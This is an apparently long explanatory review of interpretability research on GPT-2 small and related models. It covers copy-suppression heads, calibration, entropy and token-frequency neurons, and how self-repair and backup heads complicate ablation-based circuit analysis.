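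KL divergence also gives most weight to tokens that the model already considers likely, a limitation that the blog post mentions as a lesson from the project. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1% and a head lowers its logit by 1, the loss rises by about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. CSPA discards effects of this kind because it keeps only the tokens that the model predicts strongly, and this omission affects the loss but hardly changes the KL score.

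The comparison with other heads also weakens the claim. McDougall and colleagues ran CSPA on every head in the last three layers, expecting low scores for heads that aren't negative. L10H7 had the highest score, but many other heads scored above 50%. The 76.9% figure would be more impressive if unrelated heads scored close to 0.

### The unexplained part of the query

A stricter test concerns the second step, where a prediction in the residual stream makes the head attend to an earlier token. If the unembedding direction carries that prediction, this direction alone should be enough to reproduce the head's attention.

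McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score for each earlier token, using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. They kept the real keys and didn't filter the head's output. This explained 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% for the QK filter, which also leaves the output unfiltered. The two results suggest that L10H7 attends to predicted tokens, but that the unembedding direction is only part of how it finds them.

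The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words, so McDougall and colleagues also let the query use the unembedding directions of related tokens, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for each token in the vocabulary. The score rose to 61% on text they hadn't used for fitting. But two fitted numbers per token come to about 100,000, so part of the gain may reflect the fitting and not a better account of the mechanism.

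After these adjustments, 57 of 6,000 completions still differed substantially from the original model's. In 39 of these, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their approximation misses some cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head is performing a different task. That seems plausible, but it would be more convincing if they knew what the approximation leaves out.

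The copy suppression explanation leaves out the part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding direction. On IOI prompts, the largest contributions to the difference between L10H7's attention scores for the two names came from the outputs of name-copying heads L9H6 and L9H9. For both heads, the part of the output perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more than the part along it.

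The unembedding direction does have a causal effect. McDougall and colleagues isolated the part of head 9.9's output that lies along this direction, and the more of it they added to L10H7's query input, the more L10H7 attended to the right name. The parts parallel and perpendicular to this direction also seem to work together. On web text, removing either part tended to reduce attention most on the same completions. This makes it less likely that the perpendicular part reflects an unrelated reason for attending. But McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents, and the blog post describes their poor understanding of the query as the project's main limitation. It adds that they had long believed the unembedding direction was the main input, because they hadn't yet run an experiment that could show otherwise.

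### What have later experiments added?

The version of *Copy Suppression* published in November 2024 keeps the 76.9% figure and adds results for Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. On web text, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters both contain heads that suppress copied tokens, but the heads' direct effects are much smaller than in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads may spread the behaviour across them. On IOI prompts, the effects were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into positive and negative ones. According to the blog post, no other head the team examined was as clean an example as L10H7.

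*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can interpret. It found features in layer 10 that suppress tokens, and the head L10H7 contributed most to them. This agrees with the account of what the head writes, although the paper notes that features related to known behaviours are easier to spot.

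*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct behavioural test of whether L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copied tokens in general or only false ones. Ortu and colleagues had earlier found that these heads favour true answers when a prompt contains a false statement. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then starts the same sentence again for the model to finish.

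Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by different factors and counted how often GPT-2 gave the true answer on 10,000 prompts.

| Factor | True answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Strengthening the heads made the model much more accurate, until it became unstable and began to produce other tokens. Strengthening random heads in the same layers didn't have this benefit.

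Next, they replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with a factor of 5, and less than 70% with a factor of 10, although a mechanism that targets falsehoods should not affect these prompts. The heads were therefore suppressing the copied token whether or not it was true.

The heads don't seem to supply the true answer either. In 62% of the prompts, the answer appeared within the name of the subject. With a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the rest, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. One would expect this if the heads only lower a token's logit and other components determine what replaces it.

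Pythia 6.9B behaved similarly when Campregher and colleagues strengthened three of its heads. When they used a factor of 10 and the prompt contained a true statement, the model gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". The effect of some heads in this model also reversed depending on the topic. L24H5, for example, favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages could easily miss it.

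These experiments support copy suppression as a description of what the heads do to tokens they attend to. They provide less evidence about why the heads attend to those tokens, because Campregher and colleagues scaled the attention themselves.

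## Why would a model lower its own right answers?

L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name on IOI prompts, but it also slightly reduces the model's average loss on ordinary web text. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the head's direct effect, the loss rose by about 0.01, from roughly 3.03.

### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss.

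Suppose there are only two plausible next tokens, and the model always gives its top token a probability of 99%, but that token is right only 90% of the time. The table shows how the loss changes if a component lowers that probability without changing which token is on top.

| Confidence in the favourite | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |
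| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.362 |

If a model gets 90 of 100 predictions right, lowering its confidence from 99% to 90% adds 0.095 to the loss on each right prediction and subtracts 2.303 from the loss on each wrong one. Over the 100 predictions, this adds about 8.6 and subtracts about 23.0, so the average loss falls even though 90 of the predictions got worse. Lowering confidence further, to 80%, raises the average loss again. The loss is lowest when the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

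In logits, the component has to cut the favourite's lead from $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. An experimenter who tested it only on prompts where the favourite is right would see it lower the logit difference by 2.4 every time and never improve the prediction. IOI prompts are nearly all like this, because GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name the higher logit.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and training should produce such an easy improvement. The paper presents this as a conjecture and adds that the model can make the correction only if its internal state already contains information about how confident its answer will be.

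This argument predicts that the whole model will be calibrated, but it doesn't explain why separate components would do the lowering. Training could have made the name-copying heads weaker instead. One possible reason is that several heads copy the same name at once, and heads in the same layer can't read one another's outputs, but a head in a later layer can respond to their combined output. This explanation is speculative, though it would fit L10H7, which attends to tokens that earlier layers predict.

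### Do the negative heads improve calibration?

McDougall and colleagues measured how each head in GPT-2 small affects the entropy of the model's final prediction by subtracting the head's output from the logits and comparing the entropy before and after. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help pick the next token. L10H7 raises it the most, and L11H10 and L8H10 also noticeably raise it.

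Higher entropy is only an improvement if the model was too confident to begin with, so they also measured overconfidence. Let $a(p)$ be how often the model is right when it gives a prediction probability $p$. A calibrated model has $a(p) = p$, so the gap $g(p) = a(p) - p$ shows how far the model is from calibration. Let $h(p)$ be the corresponding gap for a model that is always completely certain. The overconfidence metric is a normalised inner product of the two, which amounts to

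$$\frac{\int g(p)\,h(p)\,dp}{\int h(p)^2\,dp}.$$

The overconfidence metric is 1 for a perfectly overconfident model, 0 for a calibrated one, and negative for an underconfident one. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on overconfidence by ablating the head's direct effect and reversing the sign of the resulting change in the metric. Most heads increase overconfidence by this measure, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 reduce it, and L10H7 again stands out.

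However, the preprint by McDougall and colleagues contradicts itself on the direction of the effect. It states that L10H7 decreases overconfidence, but also that removing L10H7's direct effect takes the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing something that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The published version repeats both statements. The second statement probably has the direction reversed, since the entropy result, that removing L10H7 makes the predictions more concentrated, fits the first one better. If so, the intact model is slightly underconfident, and L10H7 lowers confidence a little more than calibration requires.

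McDougall and colleagues also measured how often each head's direct effect is harmful. On a random sample of web text, most heads in layers 9 to 11 raise the loss on more than a quarter of completions. Heads L8H10 and L9H5 raise it on most completions but lower it on average, just as lowering confidence in the invented example made 90% of predictions worse but improved the average. Heads that aren't negative can therefore also do harm on many prompts, so a harmful effect on one narrow set of prompts is weak evidence about what a head does in general.

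### Three theories of why negative heads form

Even if L10H7 improves calibration, that may be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form, but call them speculative.

The heads may form to reduce **overconfidence**, which is the theory that follows most directly from the loss. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 when the token is right but, with two candidates, raises it by 2.3 when the token is wrong. A head that prevents such extreme predictions would therefore reduce the loss overall. The entropy and calibration measurements support this theory but would also fit others, because any head that suppresses the leading prediction tends to raise the entropy, whatever caused it to form. A better test would be to examine the model just as the head is forming and check whether the tokens it suppresses already have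 such high probabilities that more confidence would barely lower the loss.

Another theory is that the heads form to correct **naive copying**. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have already appeared in it, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads may learn to undo the copying where it is wrong. A clear example is L10H7 suppressing the second "love" in the proverb.

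If this theory is right, suppression should appear in training along with copying or soon after it. *Copying Before Suppression* followed one fixed set of copying heads and one fixed set of suppressing heads through the training of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, applying the same intervention to both. The copying heads were first reliably harmful at step 1,800, and the suppressing heads were first reliably helpful at step 6,000. That order fits the theory, although the gap is fairly long. But the experimenters chose the suppressing heads from the finished model, so they could have missed heads that suppressed tokens earlier and later changed roles. The suppressing heads also help on IOI, so they may have a different history from L10H7.

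A toy model suggests that copy suppression can occur without an earlier mistake to correct. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small transformer that sorts lists, in which one head learned to copy tokens and another learned to suppress them. The two heads attend to the same tokens but work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to errors in the copying head's output. The paper concludes that the suppressing head makes small adjustments to the dominant copying head, which is closer to the overconfidence theory.

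A suppressing head might also form partly because it makes for a simpler solution. In some training runs from the same experiments, the two heads divided the vocabulary between them instead of developing copy suppression. The copy-suppressing solution had a considerably lower local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a trained network's solution is. It is unclear whether this also applies to models that predict text rather than sort lists.

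The remaining theory is that negative heads might form to offset an effect of **tied embeddings**, the use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as in GPT-2. Tying tends to make each token's embedding raise that token's own logit, so the model starts out predicting that the current token will repeat. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found support this theory, since they were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT models, which all have tied embeddings. But Pythia has copy suppression heads without tied embeddings, and the fully trained L10H7 attends only weakly to copies of the current token. L10H7 may have behaved differently early in training, so it would be useful to check whether it starts out attending to the current token.

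The function words that L10H7 often fails to suppress, such as "of" and "the", fit all three theories equally well. Their unembedding vectors are shorter than average, which might make the model less confident when it predicts them. Shorter vectors also mean that tied embeddings cause less repetition for the head to cancel. And seeing "the" once is weak evidence about whether it will appear again, so there is no reason to copy it.

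McDougall and colleagues also point out that a head may form for one reason and later prove useful for another. L10H7 suppresses related forms of a word as well as exact copies, and this may have developed only after the head formed. So far, there is decent evidence that L10H7 lowers confidence and reduces the loss, but not enough to say which of these theories explains why it formed.

### Neurons that suppress likely tokens

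Some neurons, like some attention heads, work against likely predictions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix estimates its direct effect on each token. Some late neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues call prediction neurons, raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as numbers that could be years, and barely affect the rest. Suppression neurons do the reverse; one lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket.

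Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model until the last few layers, where the mix suddenly shifts towards suppression neurons. The pattern was very similar in all five GPT-2 medium models. It was also largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so tied embeddings can't be the whole cause.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, such as years. They therefore often lower the right answer, as L10H7 does on IOI prompts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain. Many neurons raise or lower the same set of tokens, and if their errors are partly independent, the combined estimate could be better calibrated than any single neuron's. This explanation is reasonable, but the activation pattern doesn't show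 that the neurons improve calibration.

### Entropy neurons

Other neurons lower the model's confidence without targeting particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one, neuron 23.945, in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. Its direct effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's, and such a uniform effect barely changes the probabilities. Yet it had the 15th largest weights of any neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so they are unlikely to persist unless they are useful.

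The neuron acts through the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its entries. Let $x$ be the residual stream after centring, $\sigma(x)$ its standard deviation, and $v$ a vector that the unembedding almost ignores, so that $W_U v \approx 0$. Adding $v$ gives the logits

$$W_U\,\frac{x+v}{\sigma(x+v)} \approx \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+v)}\; W_U\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)}.$$

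The vector $v$ disappears from the numerator but increases the denominator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If $v$ is perpendicular to $x$ and half as long, the logits shrink by about 11%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values. The normalisation scale and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. But setting a neuron to an artificial value doesn't show how the model uses it on ordinary text, and in some cases a higher activation reduced the entropy.

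In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to nearly zero. The six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively to those directions.

They then mean-ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen. If a neuron works by changing the scale, freezing it should remove most of the neuron's effect on the loss. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, the change in scale accounted for about 80% of their effect on the loss in GPT-2 small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

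Differences in training may explain part of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had a clearer set of directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, which would make it easier for entropy neurons to adjust the model's confidence.

On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, behaves much like the component in the table at the start of this section. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2 7B has a similar effect.

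The neuron also responds to copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token text and kept 11.2378's activation from rising above its first-copy average. Entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%. On text where a six-token phrase happened to repeat, it fell by up to 20%. Switching off the strongest induction head, L5H1, lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and switching off two more induction heads brought it close to its level before the repetition. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) takes this as a hint that entropy neurons may help regulate copying from the context. GPT-2 small therefore seems to have at least two ways to moderate confident copying. L10H7 lowers the logit of the copied token, and 11.2378 shrinks all the logits together.

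### Why the logit difference barely registers entropy neurons

Researchers looking for the parts of a circuit could easily overlook an entropy neuron. Many of them estimate direct effects by splitting the logits into contributions with the normalisation scale held fixed. An entropy neuron works by changing that scale, so its measured contribution is close to zero.

Recomputing the scale helps, but the logit difference may still change very little. Shrinking every logit by 10% also shrinks the difference by 10%, which is a small amount if the two answers have similar logits. The probability of the right answer can change much more, because it also depends on the logits of tens of thousands of other tokens.

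Suppose that the right name has a logit of 15, the wrong name has 14.5, and 50,000 other tokens have 5 each.

| | Before | After shrinking by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right name's logit | 15 | 13.5 |
| Wrong name's logit | 14.5 | 13.05 |
| Logit difference | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Right name's probability | 26% | 13% |

The right name's probability halves, which adds about 0.7 to the loss, but the logit difference falls by only 0.05. The effect is easier to see on IOI prompts, where the lead is larger, averaging 3.56, and the same shrinkage would reduce it by 0.36. But shrinkage can never reverse the lead, and an experimenter who compares only two names can't tell that the whole distribution has become flatter. A circuit could therefore match the model's logit difference closely and still leave out components that have a large effect on the model's confidence.

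### Token frequency neurons

A model with no information about the next token could do reasonably well by predicting tokens in proportion to their frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies. They then looked for neurons that control this shift.

Stolfo and colleagues represented token frequencies as a direction in the logits, where each token's entry is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average log frequency over all tokens. Moving the logits along this direction raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. They mean ablated each neuron in the last layer, then repeated the ablation while holding the logits constant along this direction. For some neurons, this removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss. They call these token frequency neurons.

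One of them, neuron 23.417, lowers the model's confidence by bringing its predictions closer to the token frequencies. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which suggests that the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur. Like the entropy neurons, it raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies how neurons in the final MLP layer come to specialise in rare tokens during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports a group of neurons with unusually strong influence on rare tokens, and no equivalent group for common ones. The neurons in this group tend to activate together even though they are scattered among other neurons. These findings make it more plausible that models have dedicated neurons for adjusting rare tokens, but influencing rare tokens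 is different from controlling confidence.

### Do entropy neurons explain how confident a model is?

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after the removal, but ablating them afterwards no longer affected the loss. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism.

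Calibration also got worse. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from presumably 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the earlier value as 0.0019 but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The increase can't be confidently attributed to the loss of the entropy neurons, because removing normalisation changes many other things as well. Fine-tuning may also account for part of the change in the neurons themselves, since they became less effective in a comparison model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact.

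*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after post-training, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions. It identified these neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picking the ten whose direct effects varied least between tokens. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That seems slightly too strong to me, because neurons with the same weights can still activate differently if post-training changes earlier layers. But the result does suggest that post-training alters a model's confidence with little change to the weights of the neurons that regulate it.

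## How does self-repair change what ablation shows?

A copy suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict. If an experimenter ablates the heads that predict the token, the copy suppression head has less to suppress, and the logit difference falls by less than expected. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components offset the ablation of an earlier one by changing their output. Self-repair can hide the importance of helpful components. It also means that a negative component's effect can be large, small or zero, depending on what else has been ablated.

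### Removing the heads that copy the right name

In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the right name to the output on IOI prompts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Here is an invented example of how that can happen, showing what each group of heads adds to the logit difference.

| Component | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
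|---|---|---|---|
| Name-copying heads | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative heads | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Backup heads | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Everything else | +2.3 | +2.3 | 0 |
| Whole model | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The ablation removes 3.0 logits, but later heads make up 2.5 of them. The negative heads account for 1.2 of those 2.5 logits because they lower the right name's logit by less after the ablation, though they still favour the wrong name.

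McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in GPT-2 small comes from each head. Let $x_c$ be head $c$'s direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards. The head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the heads downstream of the ablated ones. In the invented example, the negative heads' share is 1.2/2.5, or 48%. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together had a share of 39%.

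McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this 39% to copy suppression. Without its usual input from the name-copying heads, L11H10, like L10H7, attended almost equally to the two names. Its attention to them differed by only 0.0006.

The preprint is inconsistent about which heads were ablated to get the 39% figure. The text describes ablating all three name-copying heads, but a figure caption lists only the two in layer 9. Ablating the third, head 10.0, can't affect L10H7, which is in the same layer, but it could affect L11H10. The measurements also cover only attention heads, so 39% is not the negative heads' share of all self-repair in the model.

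### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching after the knockout to find out what had replaced the name-copying heads. They picked the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logit difference and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like the name-copying heads, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to the repeated name.

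Negative heads and backup heads both offset the ablation, but they do so in opposite ways.

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a name that earlier heads are copying | More | Less |
| Effect on the logit of a name they attend to | Lower it | Raise it |
| Response when the earlier heads are ablated | Suppress the right name less | Copy the right name more |

McDougall and colleagues found support for this contrast in the model's weights. They took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and calculated how strongly each later head would attend to a name that a name-copying head had copied, compared with the other 140. The copied name tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

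However, the backup heads don't seem to respond to the prediction itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name-copying heads' output that lies along the right name's unembedding direction, most backup heads' contributions to the logit difference hardly changed. Some other part of that output must be keeping them from copying the name, but it isn't clear what that part represents.

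The label "backup", like "negative", may be specific to the task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that some of the backup heads copy names on more general text when nothing is ablated. These heads also start copying names on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally read.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by treating the current residual stream as a guess and reducing its error. On this view, several heads can copy a name, and the first to do so also removes the signal that the name still needs copying. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds to it. This would explain backup heads without assuming that the model keeps spare heads in case others fail. But it can't be a complete explanation, because some components, such as induction heads, don't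 seem to be self-repaired.

### How L11H10 makes up for L10H7

In GPT-2 small, the earlier of the two negative heads, L10H7, also affects the later one, L11H10. L10H7 lowers the logit of a predicted token, which leaves less of a prediction for L11H10 to suppress. Ablating L10H7 lets the prediction reach L11H10 at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating L10H7's effect on later components while leaving its direct effect on the logits in place. L11H10 should then suppress tokens that L10H7 has already suppressed, producing too much copy suppression. The loss rose, but only about half as much when they left the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact. So up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss seems to pass through L11H10. Surprisingly, keeping this connection made little difference to the KL divergence from the original model.

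Because of this interaction, the effect of ablating both heads needn't equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier layers add 4.0 to a token's logit and each head in turn removes half of what reaches it. L10H7 removes 2.0 and L11H10 removes 1.0, which leaves 1.0. Ablating either head alone raises this to 2.0, an increase of 1.0, but ablating both raises it to 4.0, an increase of 3.0. Ablating L11H10 therefore raises the logit by 1.0 if L10H7 is running and by 2.0 if L10H7 has already been ablated.

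### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads form because of dropout, which would train a model to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. So self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

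McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's most probable token, then ablated the layer and measured how much that logit changed. For most layers and prompts, the logit changed by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to change by more because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

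McGrath and colleagues found two reasons for this. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, a later attention layer often promoted it more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. They call this lowering "erasure", and it makes these MLP layers the counterparts of negative heads.

A toy model shows why ablating only the earlier component can't distinguish erasure from backup. Suppose an earlier component adds $u$ to a logit, and a later component responds to it. If the later component is an eraser, it subtracts whatever the earlier one adds, so the total is always 0. If it is a backup, it adds nothing while the earlier component works and adds $u$ when that component is ablated, so the total is always $u$. In both cases, ablating the earlier component leaves the total unchanged. Ablating the later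 component distinguishes the two cases.

| | Earlier component running | Earlier component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the eraser | Total rises from 0 to $u$ | No change |
| Ablate the backup | No change | Total falls from $u$ to 0 |

In the intact model, the eraser is negative and the backup appears irrelevant. After the component that the eraser responds to is ablated, the eraser appears irrelevant and the backup becomes essential.

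In practice, compensation is only partial. Even in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response came more from attention layers when the ablated layer was early and more from MLP layers when it was late. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less, so self-repair in that part of the model consists mostly of negative components becoming less negative.

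These experiments ablated whole layers on a single dataset, so they can't identify which heads or neurons were responsible. McGrath and colleagues also left open what the erasing layers respond to and whether they improve calibration.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

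where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair should also be negative for a negative head. Suppose a head directly lowers the correct token's logit by 1.5, but ablating it raises the logit by only 0.5 because another head then suppresses the token more. The self-repair is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and the ablation shows only a third of the head's direct effect.

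When Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in the later layers of several models, they found partial self-repair for many of the heads, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that had directly raised the correct token's logit improved the prediction. Ablation alone would class such a head as negative on that token. To establish that a component directly lowers the correct token's logit, one therefore has to check its direct effect, because a rise in the metric after ablation isn't enough.

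Part of the self-repair comes from the final layer normalisation and involves no later head or neuron. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream smaller. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the logits that remain. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then with no other response

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

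Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.2 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is about −0.20, so removing the head raises the logit by about 0.1, even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call this a rough indication.

The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia 160M, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation reduced the scaling factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and resample ablation on 90.66%. They recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, since otherwise a component may look negative only because the ablation shrank the residual stream.

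Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. In the last MLP layer, the top compensating neuron usually had a negative direct effect, which became less negative after the ablation. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the top neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A list of erasing neurons from one task may therefore be of little use on another.

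Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can be found even if self-repair hides much of their effect. This argument supports finding the strongest helpful components, but it is much weaker for backup heads, which may contribute little until the main heads have been ablated.

### Scoring components in sets

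One response is to measure components again after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a chosen set of primary components, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. This recovers the known IOI backup heads, which measurements on the intact model may not distinguish from irrelevant heads. The paper also tests the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. However, the method requires a primary set to start from.

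*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem also affects the usual patching scores. A component's score combines its own effect with its interactions with other components. As a result, the scores miss some components in the IOI circuit and exaggerate the importance of others.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so comparing the outcomes with and without it suggests that her throw had no effect. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

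Experimenters can patch some heads in a language model while pinning chosen later heads, called witnesses, to their values from the original run, so that the pinned heads can't respond to the patch. In GPT-2 small, patching each group without witnesses gave the IOI backup heads a score of 0.74 and the main name-copying heads only 0.14. With witnesses, the backup heads scored 0.60 and the main heads 1.16, which matches their roles in the intact model much better.

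There are far too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so the experimenters developed a method called JuntaLearner. It works as follows:

1. Give every head an adjustable score, starting at zero.
2. Draw random sets of heads, favouring those with higher scores, and optionally pin some of the later heads.
3. Patch each set and measure how much the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the scores to favour sets that cause larger falls.
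5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by the adjustments recorded along the way.

The large early sets can include a main head together with its backup, so the method can detect an effect that neither has alone.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also introduce a measure called **kill**, which captures how much the intact model depends on a circuit. Whereas faithfulness tests what the circuit can do by itself, kill tests what the model loses without it:

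$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M \setminus C)$ is the metric after patching the circuit's heads and letting the rest of the model respond, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric after patching every head under consideration. A kill of 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the heads. If removing all the heads brought the logit difference to 0, the 5% drop Wang and colleagues measured would give their three name-copying heads a kill of only 0.05.

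Kill can exceed 1 if the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong answer, as negative heads do on IOI prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap it at 1 when they summarise results, so that a circuit does not score higher for doing more damage than the removal of every head. A related measure, **net**, subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. This lowers the scores of circuits that would otherwise score well only because they contain heads the model uses for every task.

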